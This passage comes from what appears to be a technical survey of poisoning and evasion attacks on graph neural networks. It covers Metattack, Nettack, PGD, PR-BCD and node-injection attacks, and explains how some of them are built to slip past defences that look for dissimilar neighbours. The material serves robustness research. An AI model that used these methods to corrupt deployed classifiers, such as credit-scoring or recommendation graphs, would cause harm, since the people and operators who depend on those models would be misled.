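The surrogate is Nettack's linear version of the GCN, which Zügner and Günnemann train for 100 steps each time. They flip whole edges because an ordinary gradient update would fill the adjacency matrix with fractional links. They also forbid flips that would leave a node with no links or noticeably change the distribution of link counts. Dropping the rule about link counts barely changed the damage on CiteSeer.

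### Two losses for an attacker without the test labels

The attacker wants to raise the error on the unlabelled nodes but doesn't know their labels. One option, called Meta-Train, is to raise the error on the labelled nodes instead, because a model that can't fit its training data will probably do badly elsewhere too. But a model can also fit its training data well and still generalise poorly, and Meta-Train doesn't optimise for that kind of damage.

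The other option, Meta-Self, uses the labels that the surrogate predicted in step 1. The attacker treats them as correct and raises the error on the unlabelled nodes directly. The surrogate still trains only on the true labels of the labelled nodes, and the attacker uses the predicted labels only to measure the error.

### Cost and cheaper approximations

A meta-gradient takes on the order of T · N² operations, where T is the number of training steps and N is the number of nodes, and Metattack computes a new one for every edge flip. Memory is the tighter limit. The attacker has to store a value for each of the N² entries of the adjacency matrix, plus the weights from all T training steps.

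The simplest shortcut is to train the surrogate and then treat its final weights as constants. This first-order approximation drops the whole training term, and in the example it gives zero.

Zügner and Günnemann propose a better approximation of the meta-gradient, called A-Meta. At each training step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the graph, treating the current weights as constants, and then sums these gradients over all steps. The loss can be the training error, the error on the predicted labels or a mixture of both. In the example, the training loss contributes 0 at θ = 0 and −0.25 at θ = 0.5. The sum equals the exact meta-gradient here, but the two generally differ. A-Meta takes about as many operations as the exact version but needs no second derivatives and no record of past weights, so its memory use falls to the order of N².

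Even so, the attack can only handle graphs of about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. PubMed has 19,717 nodes, so its adjacency matrix has 389 million entries. On PubMed, A-Meta raised the GCN's error from 13.8% to 16.4%.

### Results against a baseline that knows the labels

The most informative comparison is with DICE, short for "disconnect internally, connect externally". *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (Waniek, Michalak and colleagues, 2016) introduced it to help a group hide from community-detection software. Members cut some links among themselves and form new links with outsiders. The software looks for groups with many internal links and few external ones, so both steps help conceal the group. DICE is still used for this purpose, for example as the baseline in *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026).

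Zügner and Günnemann apply the same idea to classes. Each change in their version of DICE is chosen at random: either delete an edge between two nodes of the same class or add one between nodes of different classes. The method uses the true labels of all nodes, including the test nodes, so it has information that Metattack lacks.

They labelled 10% of the nodes, repeated each attack on five random splits and trained each model ten times per attack. The table gives the GCN's percentage error on the unlabelled nodes with 5% of the edges changed.

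| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| First-order | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| A-Meta, training labels | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 |
| A-Meta, both losses | 20.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| Metattack with true test labels | 21.0 | 34.2 | 25.6 |

The first-order attack has almost no effect, so most of Metattack's strength comes from accounting for how the graph affects training. DICE uses every node's label but is also weak on the two citation networks, so knowing the labels isn't enough to identify which edges matter. Using predicted labels instead of true ones appears to do Metattack little harm. True labels strengthened the attack on PolBlogs, made almost no difference on CiteSeer and weakened it on Cora-ML.

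The damage depends heavily on the budget. With 1% of the edges changed, Meta-Self raised the error on the citation networks by less than one percentage point. With 10% changed, the error reached 34.5% on Cora-ML, 38.6% on CiteSeer and 26.1% on PolBlogs. At 10%, Meta-Train did more damage than Meta-Self on Cora-ML and PolBlogs, despite Meta-Self's lead in the table.

On CiteSeer, changing 5% of the edges (about 188 of 3,757) was enough to make the GCN and the Column Network less accurate than logistic regression on the papers' words alone. Low homophily can have the same effect on a GCN.

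The attack transferred unevenly to other models. At the same 5% budget, the Column Network's error rose by 3 percentage points on Cora-ML, 4 on CiteSeer and 10 on PolBlogs. DeepWalk's error on PolBlogs rose from 5.3% to 59.0%, which is worse than random guessing between two classes. On CiteSeer, Meta-Self left DeepWalk's error unchanged at about 35%, while DICE raised it to 39.1%.

Metattack does much less harm when the attacker sees only part of the graph. Zügner and Günnemann ran the attack on a subgraph with 30% of the nodes, grown outwards from the labelled ones, and copied the changes to the full graph. With a 10% budget, the GCN's error on Cora-ML rose to 21.2%, versus 34.5% with full knowledge. On CiteSeer, the GCN's error went from 28.5% to 28.7%, within the margin of uncertainty, but the Column Network's error rose by about three points.

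### Swapping the weights

To find out whether the damage comes from the changed graph or the changed weights, Zügner and Günnemann trained one GCN on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a version with 25% of its edges changed. They then tested each set of weights on both graphs.

A model trained on the clean graph reached an accuracy of 0.85 on that graph and 0.83 on the poisoned one. A model trained on the poisoned graph reached only 0.52 on the clean graph and less than 0.5 on the poisoned one. Changing a quarter of the edges therefore lowers accuracy by two percentage points if the model is already trained, and by more than thirty if it trains on the changed graph. Most of the harm comes from the bad weights learned during training.

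An operator who kept the weights from before the tampering would lose very little accuracy, while one who trained on the poisoned graph and later repaired it would still have a badly damaged model until the next training run. However, Metattack chose these edges for their effect after retraining, and an attacker who knew that the weights would stay fixed would choose different ones, so the experiment doesn't show that GCNs resist evasion.

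Yoon, In and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, counted Metattack's edge flips on CiteSeer, with 10% of the nodes labelled and 5% of the edges changed. On average, 177.5 flips were between a labelled and an unlabelled node, 4.5 between two labelled nodes and only 0.5 between two unlabelled ones, although about 81% of all possible pairs consist of two unlabelled nodes. The training loss covers only labelled nodes, so edges that touch them have the largest effect on the weights. When Yoon and colleagues fixed the surrogate's weights after an initial training run, the flips spread out more evenly and the attack became weaker.

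### Which edges Metattack changes

About four fifths of Metattack's changes are insertions. Zügner and Günnemann sorted the changes that Meta-Self made on Cora-ML by type:

| Change | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Deletion | 15.3% | 3.9% |

Most of Metattack's changes reduce homophily, since they either join nodes of different classes or separate nodes of the same class. That can't fully explain the damage, because DICE makes only these two kinds of changes and is far weaker. In addition, 13.3% of Metattack's changes increase homophily.

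Zügner and Günnemann looked for other properties that might identify the inserted edges. They compared how far apart the two nodes had been, how many links each had, and how many shortest paths ran through the new edge. Metattack has a slight tendency to connect distant nodes with few links, but none of these measures clearly separates its edges from genuine ones. Why the edges are so harmful remained an open question in 2019.

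### Later refinements

Several groups kept Metattack's loop and tried to improve the gradient or the loss. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced AtkSE, an attack that addresses two sources of error in the gradient. The first arises because an edge jumps from 0 to 1 instead of changing gradually. AtkSE reduces this error with integrated gradients, computed at five points for only the 64 most promising edges. The second arises because retraining the surrogate from different random weights can reverse the ranking of two edges. AtkSE smooths this out by carrying over part of the gradient from earlier flips, which requires no extra training. It also averages over small random changes to the node features. Removing the carried-over gradient weakened the attack most often.

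The same group then changed the loss in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023). They point out that the usual loss for a node is −log p, where p is the model's probability for the node's label. Its slope has size 1/p, so a node at p = 0.1 counts four times as much as one at p = 0.4. The model has probably misclassified the first node already, and lowering its p further gains the attacker nothing. Their attack, GraD, lowers p itself, so all nodes carry equal weight. *Cost Aware Untargeted Poisoning Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2023) identifies the same problem and also changes the loss to reduce it.

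Yoon and colleagues focused on the missing edges between unlabelled nodes. Their attack, Metacon, gives the surrogate a second training objective that needs no labels. One version trains the surrogate to give a node similar outputs on the original graph and on a randomly altered copy, and to give different nodes different outputs. Unlabelled nodes then influence the surrogate's weights, so edges between them can receive high scores.

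The next table gives a GCN's percentage accuracy with 5% of the edges changed. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, and "Metattack" refers to the Meta-Self version throughout.

| Tests by | Attack | Cora | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Luo and colleagues | None | 81.7 | 84.0 | 69.9 | 95.4 |
| | Metattack | 75.8 | 76.2 | 60.4 | 75.8 |
| | AtkSE | 73.7 | 74.0 | 59.5 | 71.5 |
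| | GraD | 71.4 | 75.0 | 55.8 | 69.5 |
| Yoon and colleagues | None | 83.6 | 85.3 | 73.9 | 95.0 |
| | Metattack | 76.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 | 76.6 |
| | AtkSE | 79.5 | 80.6 | 72.0 | 78.7 |
| | GraD | 76.8 | 76.1 | 66.4 | 75.1 |
| | Metacon, cheaper version | 75.3 | 75.7 | 63.9 | 75.2 |

The improvements over Metattack don't replicate well across laboratories. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, GraD performs about as well as Metattack, and AtkSE performs worse than Metattack on all four graphs. One known difference is that these tests used only the largest connected component of each graph, whereas GraD's original results come from the full graphs. Metacon's lead is at most two points and comes only from its inventors' tests. Plain Metattack therefore remains a reasonable baseline.

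*Everything Perturbed All at Once* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that treats edges as probabilities and adjusts all of them together. Instead of fully retraining the model, it takes a single training step from weights that already fit the clean graph. The attack did nearly as much damage as the strongest existing methods, in about a sixth of the time and with about an eleventh of the GPU memory.

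The harm Metattack does also depends on the target model and how it is trained. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) reports that Metattack was nearly always less effective when the defence was trained with Adam, a widely used optimiser, instead of stochastic gradient descent. Meta-PGD, a related attack, was slightly stronger overall.

Node features also affect how well a GNN withstands Metattack. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) let Metattack change 20% of the edges and compared word-based features with features from language models. On PubMed, a GCN with word-based features had an accuracy of 74.1% after the attack. With TAPE, which encodes each paper's text together with explanations written by GPT-3.5, accuracy was 84.9%. With features from LLaMA-2 it was 73.1%, slightly lower than with word-based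 features.

The word-based GCN on Cora lost only about six points in that study, whereas a GCN on Cora-ML lost eight points in 2019 under an attack with a quarter of the budget. The reason is unclear because the two studies used different graphs and training settings, but the method evidently does not always do as much damage as it did in 2019.

### Poisoning link prediction

Link prediction estimates which pairs of nodes have, or will have, an edge between them. A social network might use it to suggest contacts. The survey *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* (2024) describes an earlier poisoning attack on this task, Opt-Attack, which degrades link predictions made from DeepWalk's node vectors.

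*Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the meta-gradient approach to the variational graph auto-encoder, which learns a probability distribution over vectors for each node and uses the vectors to reconstruct the graph's edges. The attacker trains a surrogate of the same type once, adds up the attack loss over all the training rounds, and differentiates the total with respect to the adjacency matrix. The attacker then uses the whole budget to flip the entries with the largest gradients, skipping any whose gradient sign doesn't match a possible flip. This takes much less computation than Metattack, which retrains after each flip, but it can't account for how one change alters the value of the next.

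Li, Zhuang and colleagues tested two goals on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, with 20 attempts for each setting. Their attack made the model predict a nonexistent link in 90% to 100% of attempts, compared with 60% to 70% for Metattack's approach. It made the model miss a real link in 40% to 50% of attempts, compared with 35% to 45%. Random rewiring succeeded in at most 20% of attempts on either goal. With 20 attempts, five percentage points is one success, so only the advantage in creating false links is convincing.

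The budgets were also generous for an attack on one link, ranging from 1% to 5% of all the links in the graph. On Cora, 1% is 54 changes. When the goal was to lower accuracy over a whole set of test links, the method was only slightly better than competing methods.

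## Later attacks: relaxed edges, large graphs and injected nodes

Nettack and Metattack choose changes one at a time, using a surrogate model trained on the graph's known labels, and Metattack runs out of memory at about 20,000 nodes. Other attacks remove some of these limits. One learns from the target model's outputs, several adjust many edges together or search only part of the graph, and others add new nodes without changing existing edges.

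### Learning from the model's answers

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) developed the attack in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* in parallel with Nettack. Their example is a credit-scoring model that rates people partly by their contacts. A criminal could easily improve their rating by connecting online with people who have good credit.

Their threat model differs from Nettack's in three ways. First, it is an evasion attack on a trained model that stays fixed, whereas Nettack targets a model that will be retrained. Second, the attacker changes only edges, never features. Third, the attacker needs no surrogate model. In the main setting, the attacker submits altered graphs to the real model and sees only the predicted label. In a stricter setting, the attacker may query the model about some targets but must then attack others without queries.

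Their method, RL-S2V, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries sequences of actions and learns which ones tend to earn a reward. Each action adds or deletes one edge. The reward comes after the last permitted change and is 1 if the model misclassifies the target and −1 if it doesn't. Over many attempts, the program learns to estimate the final reward each possible change will lead to. Scoring every pair of nodes would be too slow, so it picks one end of the edge first and then the other. On Cora's 2,708 nodes, that means 5,416 scores per change instead of about 7.3 million. A single graph neural network computes the scores for all targets, so the method can suggest changes for targets it has never queried.

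For node classification, Dai and colleagues let the attacker delete a single edge within two steps of the target. On Cora, their RL-S2V attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to 71.2%. Accuracy fell to 70.7% when they tried every permitted deletion, 71.3% with a gradient attack that had full access to the model, and 78.5% with a random deletion. On a fresh set of targets, without querying the model, RL-S2V lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%, about half the drop from an exhaustive search. They also attacked a network of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards, where accuracy fell from 88.7% to 85.4%.

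An attacker who sees only labels can therefore do as well as one who sees everything, at least when deleting a single edge. A typical paper has few edges within two steps to choose from, so these results are weak evidence about attacks that choose several insertions from millions of node pairs.

Dai and colleagues gave the attacker more freedom in a second task, where a model had to count the connected components of a small random graph. A simple traversal gives the true count, so they could rule out any change that altered the right answer. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, RL-S2V cut one model's accuracy from 97.5% to 58.7%.

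### Following the gradient, one edge at a time

If the attacker can train a GCN, gradients are a cheaper guide than trial and error. The fast gradient attack, or FGA, which Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, works as follows:

1. Train a GCN on the clean graph.
2. Compute the gradient of the target's classification error with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix.
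3. Find the pair of nodes with the largest gradient, ignoring pairs whose sign calls for adding an edge that exists or deleting one that doesn't.
4. Flip that pair and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

FGA computes a new gradient to choose each flip. It keeps the GCN's weights fixed throughout, so, like Nettack, it ignores how the changes affect training. Unlike Nettack, it keeps the ReLU and only estimates each flip's effect.

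In tests with at most 20 changes per target, Chen and colleagues found that FGA needed an average of 3.2 changes to fool a retrained GCN on Cora, while Nettack needed 6.1. On CiteSeer, the averages were 3.9 and 6.9. They counted each failure as 20 changes, which raises Nettack's average on Cora by about one, so failures explain only part of the gap. Letting FGA change edges anywhere in the graph lowered its Cora average only to 2.5, which suggests that most of the attack's effect comes from changing the target's own edges.

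FGA's lead evidently depends on the test, because these results conflict with two others. The gradient attack of Zügner and colleagues never beat Nettack on a GCN, and Nettack ranked first on homophilous graphs in the 2026 comparison by Ngo and colleagues.

### Treating edge flips as probabilities

A greedy attacker can't undo an early flip that turns out to be poor. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, avoid this by adjusting all possible flips together. Each pair of nodes gets a value s between 0 and 1, which measures how far the attacker has flipped it. An absent edge then has weight s and an existing edge has weight 1 − s. Because edges can be fractional, the attacker can use projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for attacking image classifiers.

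Every round has two steps. The first moves all the values in the direction that increases the attacker's loss. This can push values outside the range from 0 to 1 or make their total exceed the budget Δ. The second step, the projection, replaces them with the nearest permitted values:

s = clip(a − μ), with μ chosen so that the values of s add up to Δ

where a holds the values after the gradient step and clip sets negative numbers to 0 and numbers above 1 to 1. If clipping alone brings the total within the budget, μ is zero. Suppose the budget is one edge and three pairs have the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. Subtracting 0.3 from each gives 0.6, 0.4 and −0.1, and clipping turns the last into 0. The total is now 1. The same subtraction applies to every pair, so a pair keeps its value only if the gradient keeps pushing it up.

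A graph can't contain 0.6 of a citation, so after 200 rounds the attacker treats each s as the probability of flipping that pair and draws 20 random graphs. The attacker discards any that exceed the budget and keeps the most damaging of the rest.

### The gap between relaxed and real graphs

The graph drawn at the end can do much less damage than the fractional graph. The four-node graph used earlier to explain Nettack shows why. The target t has a margin of 1, and adding either t–x or t–y lowers it to −0.35. Suppose the budget is one edge and the attacker considers only these two. They are equally useful, so the gradient raises their values equally and each ends at 0.5.

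With both edges at half weight, the target's margin is −0.56. No real graph within the budget has a margin that low. When the attacker draws graphs at random, a quarter contain neither edge and leave the margin at 1, half contain one edge and lower it to −0.35, and a quarter contain both and exceed the budget.

The fractional graph looks better because half an edge does more than half the harm of a whole one. Raising t–x from 0 to 0.5 lowers the margin by 0.95, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowers it by only 0.40 more. Spreading the budget thinly over many pairs can therefore lower the margin more, although the attacker can't use a graph with fractional edges. Drawing several graphs and checking the loss of each reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

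Despite this gap, PGD was the strongest method that Xu and colleagues tested against a GCN with fixed weights. The table gives the percentage of test nodes misclassified after each attack changed 5% of the edges. The greedy attack is Metattack without retraining, and PGD uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, as its attack loss.

| Attack | Cora, fixed weights | CiteSeer, fixed weights | Cora, retrained | CiteSeer, retrained |
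|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 28.9 | | |
| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 | | |
| Metattack | 22.7 | 31.2 | 29.6 | 39.7 |
| Greedy | 25.2 | 34.6 | | |
| PGD | 28.0 | 36.0 | | |
| Min-max | 26.4 | 34.1 | 30.8 | 37.5 |

Metattack's weakness in the first two columns is expected, because it chooses edges for their effect on training. For models that retrain, Xu and colleagues propose the min-max attack, which alternates between improving the model's weights on the current fractional graph and adjusting the edges against those weights. It is more effective than Metattack on Cora but less effective on CiteSeer. Xu and colleagues warn that the retrained columns are not entirely fair, because their weights come from this alternating procedure and may be worse than those from ordinary training.

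### Searching a large graph in random blocks

Like Metattack, PGD needs memory for every pair of nodes, because any absent edge might be the one worth adding. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, compare the size of the full adjacency matrix with that of a list of the existing edges:

| Graph | Nodes | Full matrix | Existing edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
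| PubMed | 19,700 | 1.56 GB | 1.77 MB |
| arXiv | 169,300 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers100M | 111 million | 49 PB | 32 GB |

An attack needs several times as much memory as the adjacency matrix itself. It takes about 20 GB on PubMed and, by extrapolation, roughly an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) on Papers100M.

Their solution, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), relies on the fact that the budget is small, so nearly all the values end up at zero anyway. The attacker never stores those:

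1. Draw a random block of b pairs and set their values to zero.
2. Take a gradient step and project onto the budget, for these pairs only.
3. Discard the pairs whose value is zero and draw new random pairs in their place. If more than half the block is above zero, discard the lowest values until half of it is free.
4. Return to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Stop replacing pairs, fine-tune the remaining values with smaller steps, and draw real graphs as in PGD.

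In every round, the attacker keeps promising pairs in the block and compares them with new ones. As *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) explains, the projection enforces the budget only on average, so the attacker draws several graphs at the end and keeps the best.

Apart from what the model needs, memory grows with b, not with the number of possible pairs. Gosch and colleagues used blocks of 3 million pairs and 400 rounds on arXiv, which has about 14 billion possible pairs. Even if every round had drawn an entirely new block, the attack would have covered less than a tenth of them. They also introduced a variant, LR-BCD, that limits the changes at each node as well as in total.

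Sampling does little to weaken the attack on small graphs. When the attacker changed 10% of the edges in Cora-ML, PR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5% and PGD lowered it to 66.2%. The block size matters more on larger graphs, but Geisler and colleagues found that running the attack for longer partly makes up for a small block. Training a model on arXiv and attacking it took less than two minutes in total.

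The largest graph on which they attacked all test nodes together was Products, a network of 2.4 million shop items. Changing about 2% of the edges pushed the GCN's accuracy below 60%, the level a neural network reaches without using the links. Products has about 62 million edges, so the attacker needs well over a million changes, as well as full knowledge of the model and the labels. No ordinary user of a shop could do this, but the result shows how fragile the model is in the worst case.

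Attacks on single nodes scaled further, to Papers100M, a graph of 111 million papers. A standard GCN would be too large to run there, so Geisler and colleagues attacked PPRGo, a model built for huge graphs. PPRGo replaces repeated blending of neighbours' features with one weighted sum over the nodes that a random walk from the target visits most often. When the attacker changes the links into the target, a closed-form formula gives the new weights, so memory use doesn't depend on the size of the graph. The attack fitted on an 11 GB graphics card and succeeded on about 90% of targets when the number of changes equalled a quarter of the target's links.

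PR-BCD was much less effective on a small graph at the same relative budget. With a budget equal to a quarter of the target's links, it made a GCN with fixed weights misclassify 38% of targets in Cora-ML, the smaller graph, and 92% in arXiv. One possible reason is that a larger graph has more potentially harmful links to choose from.

All these figures are upper bounds on accuracy under the best possible attack. PR-BCD is not guaranteed to find that attack, and it needs a model with usable gradients.

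### Spending the budget on nodes that can still change

An attack meant to lower accuracy across a graph has to divide a shared budget among the nodes, and the loss function determines how. Metattack and the strongest PGD attack on Cora used cross-entropy, which favours nodes that the model already misclassifies. GraD later corrected this bias. When Geisler and colleagues attacked PubMed using cross-entropy and a budget of 1% of the edges, much of the budget went to nodes that were already misclassified. In some attacks the loss rose steadily while accuracy first fell and then recovered almost to its original level.

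One alternative, the Carlini–Wagner loss, comes from work on images. A node stops contributing to its gradient once the model misclassifies it, but all correctly classified nodes count equally. An attack can therefore use up its budget on nodes whose margins are too high for them to flip. The loss also works poorly with PGD's projection. Once a node is misclassified, the gradient no longer increases the values of the edges responsible, but the projection still subtracts μ from them in every round. The values shrink until the model classifies the node correctly again, and the cycle repeats.

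The tanh margin loss addresses both problems. If m is a node's classification margin in raw scores, the attacker maximises −tanh(m), averaged over the nodes. The tanh function is steep around zero and flat far from it. The table shows how much each loss increases for a small drop in m when there are two classes.

| Node's margin m | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|
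| 3 (safely correct) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 (barely correct) | 0.38 | 1 | 0.79 |
| −0.5 (barely wrong) | 0.62 | 0 | 0.79 |
| −3 (clearly wrong) | 0.95 | 0 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to the node in the last row, even though attacking it further gains nothing. The tanh margin gives the most weight to nodes near the decision boundary. A node keeps some weight just after it flips, which stops it from drifting back, but that weight fades as the node moves further past the boundary.

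Changing only the loss, from cross-entropy to the tanh margin, made PGD considerably stronger in tests on Cora-ML. With 1% of the edges changed, PGD lowered a GCN's accuracy by 1.2 points using cross-entropy and 3.0 points using the tanh margin. With 5% changed, the drops were 6.0 and 10.1 points. Against some models with built-in defences, however, cross-entropy did slightly more damage at the 5% budget.

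### Narrowing the list of candidates

PR-BCD samples pairs blindly. Two other attacks on single nodes use knowledge of the graph to decide where to look.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* that an attacker targeting one node does not need the whole graph. Their attack, SGA, uses the same kind of linear surrogate as Nettack, in which only nodes within two steps affect the target. It extracts that neighbourhood, adds some candidate links, and repeatedly flips the edge with the largest gradient. If the surrogate assigns the target's class a probability close to 1, the gradients almost vanish, so SGA rescales the surrogate's outputs to make the gradients usable. On PubMed, Li and colleagues measured speedups over Nettack of up to 1,976 times for direct attacks and 5,753 times for influencer attacks.

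On arXiv, with a budget of a quarter of the target's links, SGA fooled a fixed GCN on 58% of targets, compared with 92% for PR-BCD. Geisler and colleagues suggest that restricting SGA's search to a subgraph is one cause of the gap. Its linear surrogate is probably another, because the gap was much narrower when the model under attack was also linear, at 83% against 91%.

*GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) selects candidates by their position in the graph. Alom, Ngo and colleagues noticed that several gradient-based attacks tend to link the target to the same kind of node. They describe this kind of node using orbits, the 73 distinct positions that a node can occupy in the 30 connected patterns of two to five nodes. The preferred nodes mostly occupy orbits 15 and 18, which are at the tip of a tail, three or four links from another end of the pattern.

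Alom and colleagues attribute the preference to homophily. A random walk takes a long time to reach such outlying nodes, and in a homophilous graph distant nodes usually belong to other classes. Outlying nodes also tend to have few links, and a GCN gives high weight to neighbours with few links. This weighting may matter as much as homophily.

GOttack counts the orbits once for the whole graph and keeps only the nodes whose two most frequent orbits are 15 and 18. It then scores links from the target to these nodes with Nettack's surrogate loss and picks the best. In its inventors' tests, it had the highest average misclassification rate over 155 tasks and took about 55% as long as the fastest competitor. It did not lead on homophilous graphs in the comparison by Ngo and colleagues, some of whom also invented GOttack.

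### Adding new nodes

Every attack so far assumes that the attacker can alter links between existing nodes. On a social network, that means controlling other people's accounts, but anyone can open a new one. In a node injection attack, the attacker adds new nodes and chooses their features and links, leaving the existing nodes, features and edges unchanged. The budget limits how many nodes the attacker can add and how many links each can have.

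Suppose the attacker adds a new node z to the four-node graph and links it only to the target t. In t's score, z has a weight of 0.34, while t and its old neighbour a together contribute 0.78. If z's words have a margin of −3, like those of x, the target's margin falls from 1 to −0.24. A link to x did slightly more harm because it also brought in x's neighbour y. But the attacker chooses z's words, so z's margin isn't limited to those of existing nodes. If it were −10, the target's margin would fall to −2.62.

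In 2020, Sun and colleagues presented NIPA, an attack that poisons the training graph by adding false nodes. According to the survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), they argued that forging accounts is more realistic than changing existing edges. NIPA builds on RL-S2V's learning method. Another survey, *Reinforcement learning on graphs* (2022), explains that NIPA chooses both the links and the labels of the false nodes and earns a reward for lowering the model's accuracy. The false labels let it corrupt training in a way that Nettack and Metattack cannot.

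TDGIA, which Zou and colleagues published in 2021, first picks the existing nodes whose position in the graph makes them most vulnerable to a new link, and then optimises the features of the injected nodes. Injection has its advantage in the second step, since features can often take any value and gradient-based optimisation works well on them.

That freedom also makes the new nodes conspicuous. A node with a margin of −10 looks nothing like its neighbour, and a defence that cuts links between dissimilar nodes will remove it. In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022), Chen, Yang and colleagues proved that injection can do more harm than changing edges under comparable budgets. They also found that it badly damages homophily, which they measure by how similar a node's features are to its neighbours'. They therefore changed the attacker's objective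 to penalise making neighbours dissimilar. The penalty weakens the attack on an undefended model but lets it get past defences that detect dissimilar neighbours. In the example, if z had to resemble t closely enough to keep its margin at −1, the target would stay at 0.44 and the attacker would need more nodes.

Most injection attacks produce only a list of numbers for each new node. A real attacker has to write a paper or profile that the operator's software converts into those numbers, and many lists of numbers correspond to no readable text. *Intruding with Words* (2024) studied attacks that inject text and found a trade-off between how readable the text is and how much damage it does. The method that best balances the two chooses which words should appear and has a language model write a passage around them. Operators could weaken even this attack by converting text to numbers differently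 or by using a language model as the classifier.

That last defence has since become a target too. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) proposes BadGraph, an attack on graphs with text that aims to work against both graph neural networks and language models, including models that an attacker can only query.

### An exact formula for changing features

All these attacks search for good changes step by step. For feature attacks, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani showed that a simplified version of the problem has an exact solution. Their paper, *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, again starts from the GCN without ReLU. If the attacker adds a matrix ΔX to the features, the class scores of a two-layer model change by Â² ΔX W. The attacker wants to make this change as large as possible, while the squares of all the entries of ΔX may add up to at most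 γ. The best choice is

ΔX = √γ · v wᵀ

The vector v has one entry per node and depends only on the graph. The vector w has one entry per feature and depends only on the model's weights. It gives the direction in which changing the features moves the class scores most. Every node's features therefore shift in the same direction, and v sets the size of the shift, which is proportional to the square root of one more than the node's number of links. A node with 99 links gets a change five times as large as a node with three.

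This pattern is best because blending leaves it intact. Multiplying v by Â gives v again, while no pattern grows in overall size. The same v is therefore optimal for any number of layers.

The resulting attack, SepAttack, needs no gradients. For binary word features, it flips the entries that the formula ranks highest. When the attacker controls only some nodes, it applies the same proportions to those nodes, but this isn't proven optimal. SepAttack beat Nettack and the integrated-gradients attack in all 20 targeted comparisons on Cora and CiteSeer, and ran at up to about 70 times Nettack's speed. On graphs with continuous features, replacing either v or w with a random vector cut the damage by a factor of four to five.

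The formula gives the largest changes to well-connected nodes, although poorly connected nodes are easier to attack with a fixed number of false edges. Both findings hold because the attacks differ. A few false edges add little to a hub's blend of a hundred nodes, but SepAttack in its full form shifts every node the same way, so the shifts add up at a hub. If all features move by one unit and every neighbour has three links, then after one round of blending a node with three links has moved by 1 unit and a node with 99 links by 4.96.

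A larger shift also does not mean that the hub's predicted class changes more easily, because the hub's ordinary score is itself a sum over its 99 neighbours. If they mostly raise the correct class's score, the hub's margin is larger too, and the attacker must shift the scores further to change the prediction. The formula maximises the total movement of the scores, whereas the results for edge attacks measure how many predictions flip.

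## When a small change to a graph changes the right answer

By definition, an adversarial example changes a model's prediction without changing the correct label. Since nobody can check this by eye on a large graph, most attack studies cap the number of changes and assume that a few changes can't alter the correct label. That assumption is doubtful for a node with only a few links.

Zügner and colleagues saw that a cap on the number of changes might not be enough, so they added two tests to Nettack to check whether anyone would notice the tampering.

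### Nettack's two tests

The first test concerns link counts. In many networks, the share of nodes with d links falls roughly in proportion to d^(−α), a pattern called a power law. Nettack estimates the exponent as

α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln( dᵢ / (d_min − ½) )

where the sum covers the n nodes that have at least d_min links. It makes this estimate for the clean graph, for the altered graph and for the two lists of link counts pooled together, and then computes

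Λ = 2 [ ℓ(clean) + ℓ(altered) − ℓ(pooled) ]

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood of the link counts under the fitted power law. Λ is close to zero if one exponent describes both graphs about as well as a separate exponent for each. Nettack accepts an edge change only if Λ stays below about 0.004.

That threshold reverses the usual priorities of a significance test. With the conventional p-value of 0.05, the test would flag a graph when Λ exceeds 3.84, and two samples from the same power law would cause a false alarm only one time in 20. Zügner and colleagues argue that someone looking for tampering would worry more about missing it. They couldn't easily calculate the probability of a miss, but it falls as the false-alarm rate rises, so they set the p-value at 0.95. Two graphs drawn independently from the same power law would fail this test 19 times out of 20. An attacked graph can still pass because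 it is a near-copy of the original, with almost all its link counts unchanged.

The second test concerns words. Removing a word is always allowed, but an added word has to fit the words already in the paper. Nettack builds a network of words, linking two words if they occur together in at least one paper. It then imagines a walker who starts at a random word of the target paper and takes one step along a random link. The probability of landing on a new word i is

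p(i | S) = (1/|S|) Σ E(i, j) / d(j), summed over the words j in S

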